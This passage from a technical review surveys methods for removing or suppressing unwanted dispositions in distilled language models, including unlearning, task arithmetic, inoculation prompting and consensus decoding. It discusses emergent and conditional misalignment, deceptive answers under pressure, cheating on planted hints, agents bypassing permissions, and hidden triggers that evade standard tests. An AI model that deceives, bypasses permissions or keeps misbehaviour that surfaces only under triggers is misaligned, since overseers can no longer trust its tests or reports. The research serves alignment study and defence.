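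STIFLE's independence assumption is doubtful for such dispositions. If persistence helps with difficult problems, datasets that teach more problem-solving will probably also teach more persistence. Egan and colleagues think this link is unlikely for the traits that subliminal learning is known to carry, such as preferences, sycophancy and misalignment, because the skills don't require them. They also note that the assumption fails only if the link holds across the whole collection of datasets, so more varied tasks should help. Variety helps less if persistence is useful in every task the developer cares about.

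The method fails on the earlier three-dataset example if the skill strengths stay at 5, 1 and 3 but persistence is always a third as strong, at 1.67, 0.33 and 1. The three updates then lie on one line, so the method cannot separate persistence from skill. Its estimate of persistence is 10% persistence and 90% skill, the same as the plain average, and removing it would delete everything the student had learned.

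A correlation is less harmful when the teacher also has a fixed surplus of persistence. Suppose the persistence strengths are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, each equal to 0.7 plus a tenth of the skill strength. With a very small constant added to the scatter matrix, STIFLE finds a direction whose removal barely changes the skill and lowers persistence to 0.51, 0.11 and 0.31. This removes the fixed surplus and leaves roughly the part that grows with the skill.

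A developer might want this result, but the calculation can't show that the skill needs the remaining persistence. A teacher might also become more deceptive on difficult problems even though deception doesn't help it solve them. Deception would then correlate with the skill, and STIFLE would leave the correlated part of the deception in the student. To test whether a skill needs a disposition, the developer has to remove the disposition and measure the skill, preferably on problems difficult enough for persistence to matter.

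Routing has the same problem with its labels. If a developer flags the records in which an agent's persistence led it to bypass a permission, the features that the forget adapter learns from them may also help with honest work, so deleting those features could make the agent give up too easily. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues discuss a similar case in biology, where general knowledge overlaps with the knowledge needed to build a weapon. They accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm another, and argue only that routing could reduce the loss.

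A developer could try to confine such a disposition to the situations where the skill depends on it, instead of removing it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured something like this with bad medical advice, because the narrow task and the misalignment can't be cleanly separated in that case. They wanted a small Qwen model to keep giving subtly bad medical advice but behave normally elsewhere.

GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, while the model followed its medical training as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning (2.28 on a scale from 0 to 5). Removing the corresponding direction from the finished model's activations reduced misalignment to 0.3% but also lowered the medical score to 1.18. At least in this model, training could weaken the disposition on general questions while preserving it on medical ones.

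Confining persistence to honest work would likewise require a narrow solution, which training doesn't favour when the data covers only one kind of situation. In the toy case of medical advice, adding examples from other subjects that require no shift forces $b$ to zero and $w$ to 2. For persistence, the corresponding data would show the teacher repeatedly trying to fix a failing program and stopping when someone refuses it access. The student could then learn when to persist, if the teacher stops in such cases or the developer takes those examples from another source.

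## Removing a disposition after fine-tuning

A developer may discover a disposition only after training the student. Repeating the distillation with a better method is expensive, and the developer may no longer have access to the teacher. STIFLE can edit a trained student, but it needs several datasets from the same teacher. Other repairs train the student further, edit its weights, or use its outputs to train a replacement.

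### Corrective fine-tuning

The simplest repair is more fine-tuning on good examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they instead trained it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the rate was 0.5% after the same number of steps.

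Training seems to favour general solutions when correcting a disposition as well as when instilling one, since a little good advice on one subject can improve a model's behaviour on others. The narrow habit of writing insecure code is harder to remove, since the model repaired with health advice still wrote it more often than the one repaired with secure code. In distillation, good examples from outside the teacher's subject might therefore correct the student's disposition without disturbing its skill.

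*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four datasets for repairing misaligned models, each with 2,000 examples. Two contained correct financial or medical advice, and one contained general-knowledge questions. In the fourth, the model had to pick which of two summaries it had written itself. One of the models was a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes. All four datasets reduced its average misalignment over four tests from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. The choice of dataset mattered more in Qwen2.5-32B, where correct advice worked best and training the model to recognise its own summaries worked worst.

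Corrective fine-tuning therefore takes little training, and the developer may not need to know what the disposition is. But most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, and Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse. Even in their experiment, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. A model can also score well on general questions and still be misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models that, after benign fine-tuning, remained misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data.

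### Subtracting a weight vector

Another repair edits the weights directly. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea, with toxic text as one of its targets. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model to show the unwanted trait, then subtracts the resulting change from the student:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{student}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trait}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

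Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. Making the vector takes one training run, and the developer can then reuse it on other students of the same base model.

The vector contains everything the trait data teaches, including its format and length. Training two models on contrasting data and subtracting one from the other can reduce this problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues do this for writing styles in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. If the malicious and harmless examples have the same format, most of what the two models learned about format should cancel.

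The strength of the edit also matters. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tested this in image classifiers, using edits that came from other models. At a strength of $\lambda = 0.5$, the edit lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the unwanted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tests. At $\lambda = 1$, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. The second half of the edit therefore lowered accuracy on the unwanted task by about half as much as the first half, but lowered accuracy on the control tests by about three times as much. Beyond $\lambda = 1$, all three accuracies fell together.

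Some newer methods avoid training a bad model. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) converts steering vectors into weight changes that a developer can add or subtract. Noël examined eleven open models in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* and found that sycophancy in ten of them depended mainly on the largest directions of one weight matrix. Shrinking the dominant direction reduced sycophancy on forced-choice questions, and amplifying that direction made neutral models sycophantic.

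These results concern traits that a developer can name and demonstrate. Even then, the vector may not match what a particular student learned. In OLMo, training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code shifted activations in unrelated directions, so a vector trained on one might do little against misalignment from the other.

### Unlearning a behaviour instead of a fact

Machine unlearning was developed largely to remove knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. The developer supplies a forget set of unwanted material and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. The most direct objective, gradient difference, raises the loss on the first and lowers it on the second:

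$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the unwanted behaviour has gone. In an extreme example from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a note that a professor had chosen option E. Unlearning of this kind cut the rate at which hints changed the model's correct answers to wrong ones from 71.9% to 0.6%, but the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

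Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits this damage. If $r$ is the change in an unwanted response's log-probability since unlearning began, its loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right)$$

The slope of this loss falls from 1 at the start to about 0.09 when $\beta r$ reaches −3, so training has little further effect on a response that is already unlikely.

NPO still needs a list of things to forget, and there is no such list for a disposition. To make a model less sycophantic, for example, a developer has to remove its tendency to agree under pressure. The model may know the right answer even when it agrees with a user's wrong one, and the developer wants it to keep that knowledge. It should also still be able to say "you're right", since sometimes the user is right.

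The developer can collect examples of the unwanted disposition from the model itself. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to be sycophantic and uses its answers as the forget set. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with pressure to deceive, such as an instruction to please a user who has given a wrong answer. They keep the question only if the model tells the truth when asked neutrally and contradicts it under pressure.

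They then compared three ways of using these pairs on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. NPO made the deceptive answers less likely. A second method trained the model to give its neutral reasoning and answer under pressure. Their own method, PACT, did the same but added a few words to the reasoning, stating that the pressure was present and would not change the answer. PACT also trained on harmless uses of system prompts.

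The table shows the percentage of the model's answers under pressure that were deceptive, how many of 30 secrets it kept when asked to, and the percentage of harmless system-prompt instructions it followed.

| Method | R1: deceptive | Secrets | Instructions | QwQ: deceptive | Secrets | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 50.4 | 28 | 82.4 | 66.6 | 27 | 94.2 |
| NPO | 25.0 | 25 | 82.6 | 2.5 | 18 | 96.6 |
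| Neutral answers | 2.5 | 2 | 54.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 74.8 |
| PACT | 2.5 | 25 | 81.4 | 1.0 | 28 | 93.6 |

NPO trains a model against unwanted answers without showing it what to say instead. Most of the suspect QwQ answers that Tang and Khanna checked no longer made the false claim but were still flattering. Training on neutral answers removed the deception but taught the models to ignore their system prompts. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so ordinary tests of skill would not have revealed this side effect.

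PACT avoided most of the damage, but it also made the models less likely to accept help. On questions QwQ couldn't answer alone, it agreed with a user's correct suggestion 82% of the time before PACT and 30% of the time after. A disposition is rarely clearly separate from related behaviours, so the developer has to decide which of those behaviours to preserve and include examples of them.

### Why the behaviour returns

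Ten training steps on deceptive answers reversed most of PACT's effect on QwQ. The rate at which the model repeated false claims rose from 2.9% to 59.3%, compared with 71.1% before unlearning. By contrast, the deception did not return when Tang and Khanna took models they had trained on neutral answers and trained them for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why good behaviour isn't enough to keep a removed disposition from returning. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. Then they trained the first model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They trained a randomly initialised student the same way. When they then trained all three on Korean, the first model recovered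 it quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

A toy case shows how two models with nearly the same outputs can differ in this way. Suppose an ability requires the product of two weights, $gw$, to equal 10, and unlearning sets $g$ to 0 but leaves $w$ at 10. Retraining by gradient descent on the squared error then increases the product at an initial rate proportional to $g^2 + w^2$, which is 100. In a new model with both weights at 0.1, this sum is 0.02. Neither model shows the ability at first, but the product starts growing about 5,000 times as fast in the unlearned model. The new model speeds up as its weights grow, but still takes about 20 times as long to bring the product to 9.

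According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), training against toxic language with DPO leaves most of the toxic directions in the weights, and small changes elsewhere let the model bypass them. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that a behaviour can return under later training even though the weight edit that suppressed it is still there. A developer therefore can't confirm that a repair still works by checking that the edit has survived.

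He and colleagues tried to make repairs last by training a model to recover from its own bad beginnings. Their method, PEARL, has three steps:

1. Collect bad responses from the misaligned model and cut them off at random points.
2. Have the model under repair continue from these fragments, as well as answer ordinary prompts.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward good continuations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely covers responses that start badly, because a partly repaired model seldom produces them. PEARL worked well against broad misalignment from insecure code, but its effect on cheating with hints was less durable. In GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL reduced the cheating rate from 70.3% to 2.0%. Retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating raised it to 21.8%, compared with about 35% after ordinary corrective fine-tuning. In the smaller Qwen model, corrective fine-tuning withstood the same retraining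 better than PEARL did.

### Distilling the repaired model

The result with the random student suggests another approach, which is to suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new model on the first model's output probabilities. The new model should learn to behave like the first without copying the weights that make relearning easy. Lee and colleagues tested this with Korean and with multiplication and division. The new models relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

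Training from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version, UNDO. It damages the repaired model's weights with noise $N$ and distils the repaired model into the damaged copy:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}} + \alpha\beta N$$

A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, which slows relearning but requires more training to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80% of the compute. Using UNDO to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by 4.9% on average, possibly because, as the UNDO paper suggests, the model was distilled on too little data.

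The repaired model also has to be a good teacher. *DUET* (2026) distilled from a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged, and the student copied the damage. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) combines the outputs of three models to suppress unwanted material, then trains the original model to reproduce the combined output. Because that student starts from its old weights, the Korean experiment suggests that the material could return quickly.

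### Whether the second distillation carries the trait

Lee and colleagues removed abilities, but distilling away a disposition is riskier because subliminal learning can carry it through outputs that show no sign of it. A randomly initialised student is fairly safe from the transfer described by Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which requires the teacher and student to share a starting point, but it could still pick up a disposition from prose, as students from other model families do.

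A developer is more likely to start from a fresh copy of the base model, which shares its starting point with the repaired teacher. Let $\Delta_{\text{trait}}$ be the weight change that gave the teacher its trait and $\Delta_{\text{repair}}$ the change that suppressed it. For small changes, the overlap between the student's first step and the trait is proportional to

$$\|J\Delta_{\text{trait}}\|^2 + (J\Delta_{\text{trait}})\cdot(J\Delta_{\text{repair}})$$

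where $J$ describes how the weights affect outputs on the distillation data. The first term favours transfer. The second has to be negative and at least as large to prevent it, so the repair must cancel the trait's effect on the distillation data itself. If the developer repaired the teacher's answers to ethical questions and then distils on mathematics, the second term could be close to zero. The student might then acquire a trait that its teacher no longer shows.

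UNDO's student lies between these cases. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it keeps 40% of the value of each of the teacher's old weights, plus noise. Nobody has measured whether that is enough for a disposition to transfer. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists whether traits persist over repeated distillation as a question for future work.

### Consensus decoding

A developer with several fine-tuned models can suppress a disposition without removing it from any of them. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune one copy of the base model on each of several datasets for the same task. The models then write a response together, one token at a time. The simplest version of the method scores each candidate token by the lowest probability any model gives it, then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

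Suppose one model assigns "panda" a probability of 40% and "eagle" 5%, while another has these reversed. Averaging them would give each animal 22.5%. Taking the minimum gives each a score of 5% and leaves 55% for everything else, so after rescaling each animal has a probability of about 8%. The models can still teach a skill they share. A second version compares each model with the base model and keeps only changes that all the models make in the same direction.

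The models keep their dispositions, and running all of them for every token takes a lot of compute. Narang and colleagues therefore train a fresh copy of the base model on the responses the models write jointly. They tested this with two models that had both learned to end responses with a joke. One had also picked up a preference for pandas from number sequences, and the other a preference for eagles. The new student ended 86% of its responses with a joke, and its preferences for the two animals exceeded the base model's by a total of 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.56 points for the joint decoder.

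A second distillation from the same starting weights did not bring the preferences back. This is encouraging, but consensus decoding removes most of the bias from the distillation data token by token, and a repair on other prompts may not do this.

In a more practical test, four models learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. When all four models had to agree, the distilled students classified 86 to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5 to 5% of answers. The share of bad medical answers rose to 45% (36 of 80) when only three models had to agree and three had learned the bad advice.

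Consensus decoding assumes that more of the datasets share the skill than share any one unwanted disposition. This assumption fails if a single teacher wrote all the datasets. The method would then preserve whatever is most consistent across them, which Egan and colleagues treat as a possible unwanted trait. A developer would therefore need datasets from teachers whose dispositions differ.

### Repair and prevention on the same trait

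Good data can have different effects before and after harmful training. Tagade and colleagues also trained models on their four datasets before the harmful training instead of after it. Starting with correct financial and medical advice left Qwen more misaligned after training on risky financial advice than no preparation did, even though the same advice had repaired Qwen best when used afterwards. Training a model to recognise its own summaries was the weakest repair for Qwen but the most consistent preparation across the three models tested.

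Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that good examples have more effect when they come after the bad ones. A model trained on a mix of 6,000 secure and insecure code examples still became mildly misaligned when a quarter of them were secure. That is 1,500 good examples, about ten times as many as were needed to repair the model afterwards.

He et al. compared repairs with inoculation prompts in GPT-OSS-20B. Without a defence, training on insecure code made 29.5% of the model's answers misaligned. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after each defence, before and after further training on insecure code.

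| Method | Before further training | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Prevention: inoculation prompt | 3.4 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Repair: 6,000 secure-code examples | 4.6 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Repair: 500 safe answers | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Repair: reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Repair: PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

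The inoculation prompt and ordinary corrective fine-tuning performed about equally well, both immediately and after further training. PEARL did much better, though it used up to three times as many sampled responses as ordinary reinforcement learning. Every treated model became misaligned more slowly than the original model, which doesn't fit the usual pattern of rapid relearning. The safe answers and rewards may have taught the models something new as well as suppressing what they had learned earlier.

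Inoculation needs no extra training data, so it remains the easier choice for a developer who suspects the disposition in advance. PEARL requires both a misaligned model to supply the bad beginnings and a judge that can recognise the disposition, which makes it unsuitable for a disposition nobody has noticed.

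## Whether a disposition is gone or only hidden

A student that gives no misaligned answers in a test may have lost the disposition, or may show it only in situations the test leaves out. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by asking eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with a neutral system prompt or none. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts to look more like the training data, and models that had passed the usual test then gave misaligned answers. They call this conditional misalignment, and the feature of the prompt that brings it out is a trigger.

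### Dilution, correction and inoculation

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. The table gives the percentage of answers to general questions that were misaligned.

| Remedy | Model and bad data | Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
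|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o, insecure code | Instruction to answer as a Python string | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Dilution with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1, insecure code | Instruction to answer as a Python string | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o, insecure code | Instruction to answer as a Python string | near 0 | 0.4 |
| Users ask for the code for a class | GPT-4.1, insecure code | Note about preparing a class | near 0 | 7.1 |
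| Inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1, false trivia answers | The inoculation prompt | near 0 | 21.6 |

Dilution hid the problem most effectively. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the trigger. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and was as truthful as the original model on a standard test, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

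As in the toy case of medical advice, harmless examples from other subjects push the student toward a narrow solution. They teach it not to misbehave in general, but harmless chat doesn't train it out of misbehaving around code. A narrow trigger can still produce broad misbehaviour, since the Python instruction brought out harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming.

Corrective fine-tuning worked much better than dilution. With the trigger, its rate was 0.4%, about ten times the rate without the trigger but far below the 22.3% for dilution.

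The fourth row qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that models did not become broadly misaligned when users asked for insecure code for a class. In GPT-4.1, some misalignment had evidently become tied to such requests. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect (0.3%).

Inoculation left the least predictable triggers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also led it to give misaligned answers. These harmless prompts did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

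Another dataset contained 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one model. In the other nine, the rate was usually close to zero without the prompt and almost 100% with it.

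The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of these models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts worked as triggers. One training run with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what remains after inoculation.

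Two changes to the training data helped. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written, instead of answers by Qwen3-32B, the rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and milder triggers stopped working. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers and reasoning gave a rate of 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Much of that drop may come from the format, because answers with empty reasoning tags gave 6.3%. Ordinary distillation trains the student on text it didn't write, so it resembles training GPT-4.1 on Qwen3-32B's answers, which gave the higher rate.

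### When a trait is tied to the training prompt

A fixed training prompt can hide a trait even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait. Suppose every training example has the same system prompt, and the data requires a shift of 1 toward some trait. The student can produce the shift with a constant $b$, which acts everywhere, a weight $w$, which acts only when the prompt is present, or both. Gradient descent from zero changes both equally and stops at $b = w = 0.5$. Without the prompt, the trait appears at half strength, although nothing has inoculated the student against it.

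If the data instead uses $N$ different prompts equally often, each with its own weight, each weight receives only $1/N$ of the gradient that $b$ does. Training then stops at

$$b = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

With nine prompts, 90% of the shift remains when all of them are removed. The calculation is the same for a skill and a bad disposition, so a fixed prompt can also hide a skill the developer wanted to teach.

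In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for this effect, which they call conditionalisation. They repeated seven setups from the two original inoculation papers. In each, they compared a fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings of it (thousands, where the dataset was large enough) and with irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that honey never spoils. The table gives their ratings of the evidence.

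| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | Inoculation also suppresses the desired trait | Rephrasing restores suppressed traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capital letters | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
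| Hard-coded programming solutions | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Hostile Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the insecure-code experiments, one irrelevant prompt substantially reduced broad misalignment, and rephrasing the inoculation prompt removed its benefit entirely. Using one neutral prompt in training and another in testing also lowered the measured misalignment. For some pairs of styles, rephrasing restored the desired style while the unwanted one stayed low, but in most setups the unwanted trait returned too.

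Rephrasing is an imperfect control because it may weaken real inoculation as well as conditionalisation, and because a student could still use the rephrasings' shared meaning as a trigger. Riché and Warncke trained only one model for each result. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, acts mainly on the unwanted trait, but that part of its measured success comes from the mismatch between training and test. They can't say how large that part is, and it seems to differ a lot between setups.

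### Which prompts bring a trait back

How closely a prompt's wording matches the inoculation prompt does not reliably predict whether it will bring the disposition back. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated with the malicious prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by the activations they produce just before the model answers. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models against five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

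The more closely a prompt's activations matched those from inoculated training examples, the more misalignment the prompt brought back. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of meaning between the texts. For a habit of writing in capitals, activations gave correlations of about 0.9, while similarity of meaning did not predict the effect. Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation, which inflates the results, and they haven't shown that the similar activations cause the behaviour. A developer could still use this measure to rank thousands of prompts and test the highest-ranked ones.

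Inoculation at an earlier stage of training has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to associate unsafe behaviour with an invented token. Prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often still triggered the behaviour, though the effect varied widely in strength between runs.

An inoculation adapter protects better than an inoculation prompt, perhaps because the developer removes the adapter before deployment, so no user can restore it with a prompt. Riché and colleagues compared the two in three setups where inoculation prompts had left triggers. They tried to bring out the unwanted trait with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Students trained with inoculation prompts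 showed the trait under all four kinds of prompt. Among the adapters, the versions that retain more of the desired trait also left more of the unwanted trait hidden. The basic adapter added no new triggers, the gated version added a few weak ones, and the complementary version added clear ones in two setups. The complementary version's triggers were still weaker than those left by inoculation prompts.

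Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model to look for prompts that produced harm. They pooled the 50 worst prompts from each model and tested every model on the whole pool. Students trained with the basic and gated adapters were not significantly more misaligned than the original model on these prompts. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence because an auditor can easily miss a rare trigger.

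### Stratified inoculation

If every example has the inoculation prompt, the data doesn't show what the student should do without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes to supply this information with a few clean examples:

1. **Select.** Use a classifier to find examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait.
2. **Separate the prompts.** Put the inoculation prompt on everything else, including uncertain cases, and give the clean examples a variety of other prompts.
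3. **Repeat.** Reuse the clean examples until they make up about a quarter of the training data.

When the goal was to teach French without capital letters, the clean examples used four kinds of prompt: neutral prompts, statements of an unrelated fact (about snow leopards, for example), requests for lowercase letters, and instructions to reject a request to use capitals. In the toy case, clean examples without the inoculation prompt require $b = 1$ for French and $b = 0$ for capitals, values that the inoculated examples did not determine.

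Across five setups, the researchers filled 1,250 of 5,000 training positions with 250 distinct clean examples. Under prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the resulting students showed it about as rarely as students trained only on clean data. They also kept more of the desired trait than students trained with ordinary inoculation. Varied prompts worked better than one neutral prompt, and the benefit extended to kinds of prompts not used in training.

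Inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm, but treating a bad example as clean increased the unwanted trait, both by default and under similar prompts. This is a problem for distillation from a teacher whose disposition leaves no visible sign, because no classifier can select clean examples from that teacher's data, and the developer would have to get them from another source.

The exact inoculation prompt still brings the trait back. Pairing the prompt with some clean answers weakens this effect. Another option is to put a password in the inoculation prompt, train the student to behave well when the password is missing or wrong, and block the password after deployment. In some setups, the password alone brought out part of the unwanted trait.

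A developer can also train against the trigger. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models to answer the same way with the inoculation prompt as they did without it. Misalignment under the prompt fell to near zero in three models, and paraphrases of the prompt also lost most of their effect. But each test used only 40 answers, and the method requires a known trigger. It also requires a model that answers well without the trigger, so it wouldn't help a student that misbehaves by default.

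### Designing a better test

A test should include the system prompt, format and subject of the training data, as well as neutral contexts and contexts that share only some of these features. The developer should also give the same prompts to the original model, because a prompt can elicit the behavior directly. For example, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is a request for malice, so a high rate of malicious responses to it doesn't by itself show that training left a hidden disposition. To compare two training methods fairly, Riché and Warncke recommend using one system prompt for the baseline, another for the method and a third for testing, so that the prompt changes for both students.

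Activations can reveal a trait that the answers don't show. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, owl-loving teachers each wrote numbers to train a student, which wrote numbers to train the next student, and so on for ten generations. The last students mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in none of 180 answers with an empty one. With the empty prompt, their activations were still shifted along the teachers' owl direction, by more than a quarter of the teachers' own shift. A chain that began without an owl-loving teacher had almost no shift.

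Adding a last-generation student's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even with the empty prompt, so the trait was still in the weights. But the researchers knew to look for owls, and they could not have measured the shift along the owl direction without the teachers.

The result also depends on when the developer runs the test. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, misalignment was low after one pass through the data and had returned after two. Some of Liu and colleagues' students moved toward the owl early in training and then moved back. A single test would miss this reversal, and if run early it could wrongly suggest that the transfer lasted. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early let models learn a task without becoming misaligned. A developer could find that stopping point only by measuring both the skill and the trait several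 times during training.

Fine-tuning on harmless data changes a model too, so a measured change needs a control. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares training on reckless sports advice with training on harmless answers to the same questions. In one of the four models, the harmless answers moved the model's measured traits 72% as far as the reckless ones. The size of that change alone would have been a poor warning of misalignment, because at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training in any model, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% after reckless training. Not all changes make a model worse, either. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers more than 200 fine-tuned models, scores moved toward misalignment in many categories but became safer on copyright.

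A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data and, for twelve datasets, trained a control on good answers to the same prompts. If $r$ is how often a model shows a behaviour, they define the change as

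$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Averaged over the eight models, training on misaligned mathematics data raised deception by a $\Delta$ of 0.31, and training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18. A model that went from deceiving in 60% of answers to 72.4% would have a $\Delta$ of 0.31. Training on either dataset gave a score of 0.00 on the eight usual questions. The rate on those questions tracked the overall amount of change fairly well, but among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

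The developer should measure general ability separately. Ministral-3-14B changed most in these tests but also lost almost seven percentage points in general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that the LoRA adapter may have had little effect on its unusual architecture. The developer should also measure the desired trait in the same contexts as the unwanted one, because conditionalisation can hide both.

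### Traits that nobody has tested for

A developer who doesn't know about a trait can't write a question to test for it, and asking the usual questions more often doesn't help. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, its true rate on those prompts is probably below 0.4%, but its rate on other prompts could be higher. Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 realistic prompts and produces a bad answer 22% of the time. The developer would need about 13,600 different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and might then dismiss it as noise.

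Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE for unknown traits that appear consistently across tasks, so it may miss a trait that depends on a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making general tests as broad as possible, though they doubt this would reliably find unknown triggers. Alternatively, they suggest using tools that search for unintended behaviour based on the structure of the training data.

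The developer knows what the training data looks like, and could combine its formats, subjects and system prompts with ordinary questions to make test prompts. The developer could give these to both the student and a control student trained on similar data from another teacher. A judge could then look for any systematic difference between their answers, without a list of traits to check. This would have a good chance of finding the Python trigger. It would be less useful for finding a trait like the preference for owls, which appears only when someone asks about animals.

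### When hiding a trait is still an improvement

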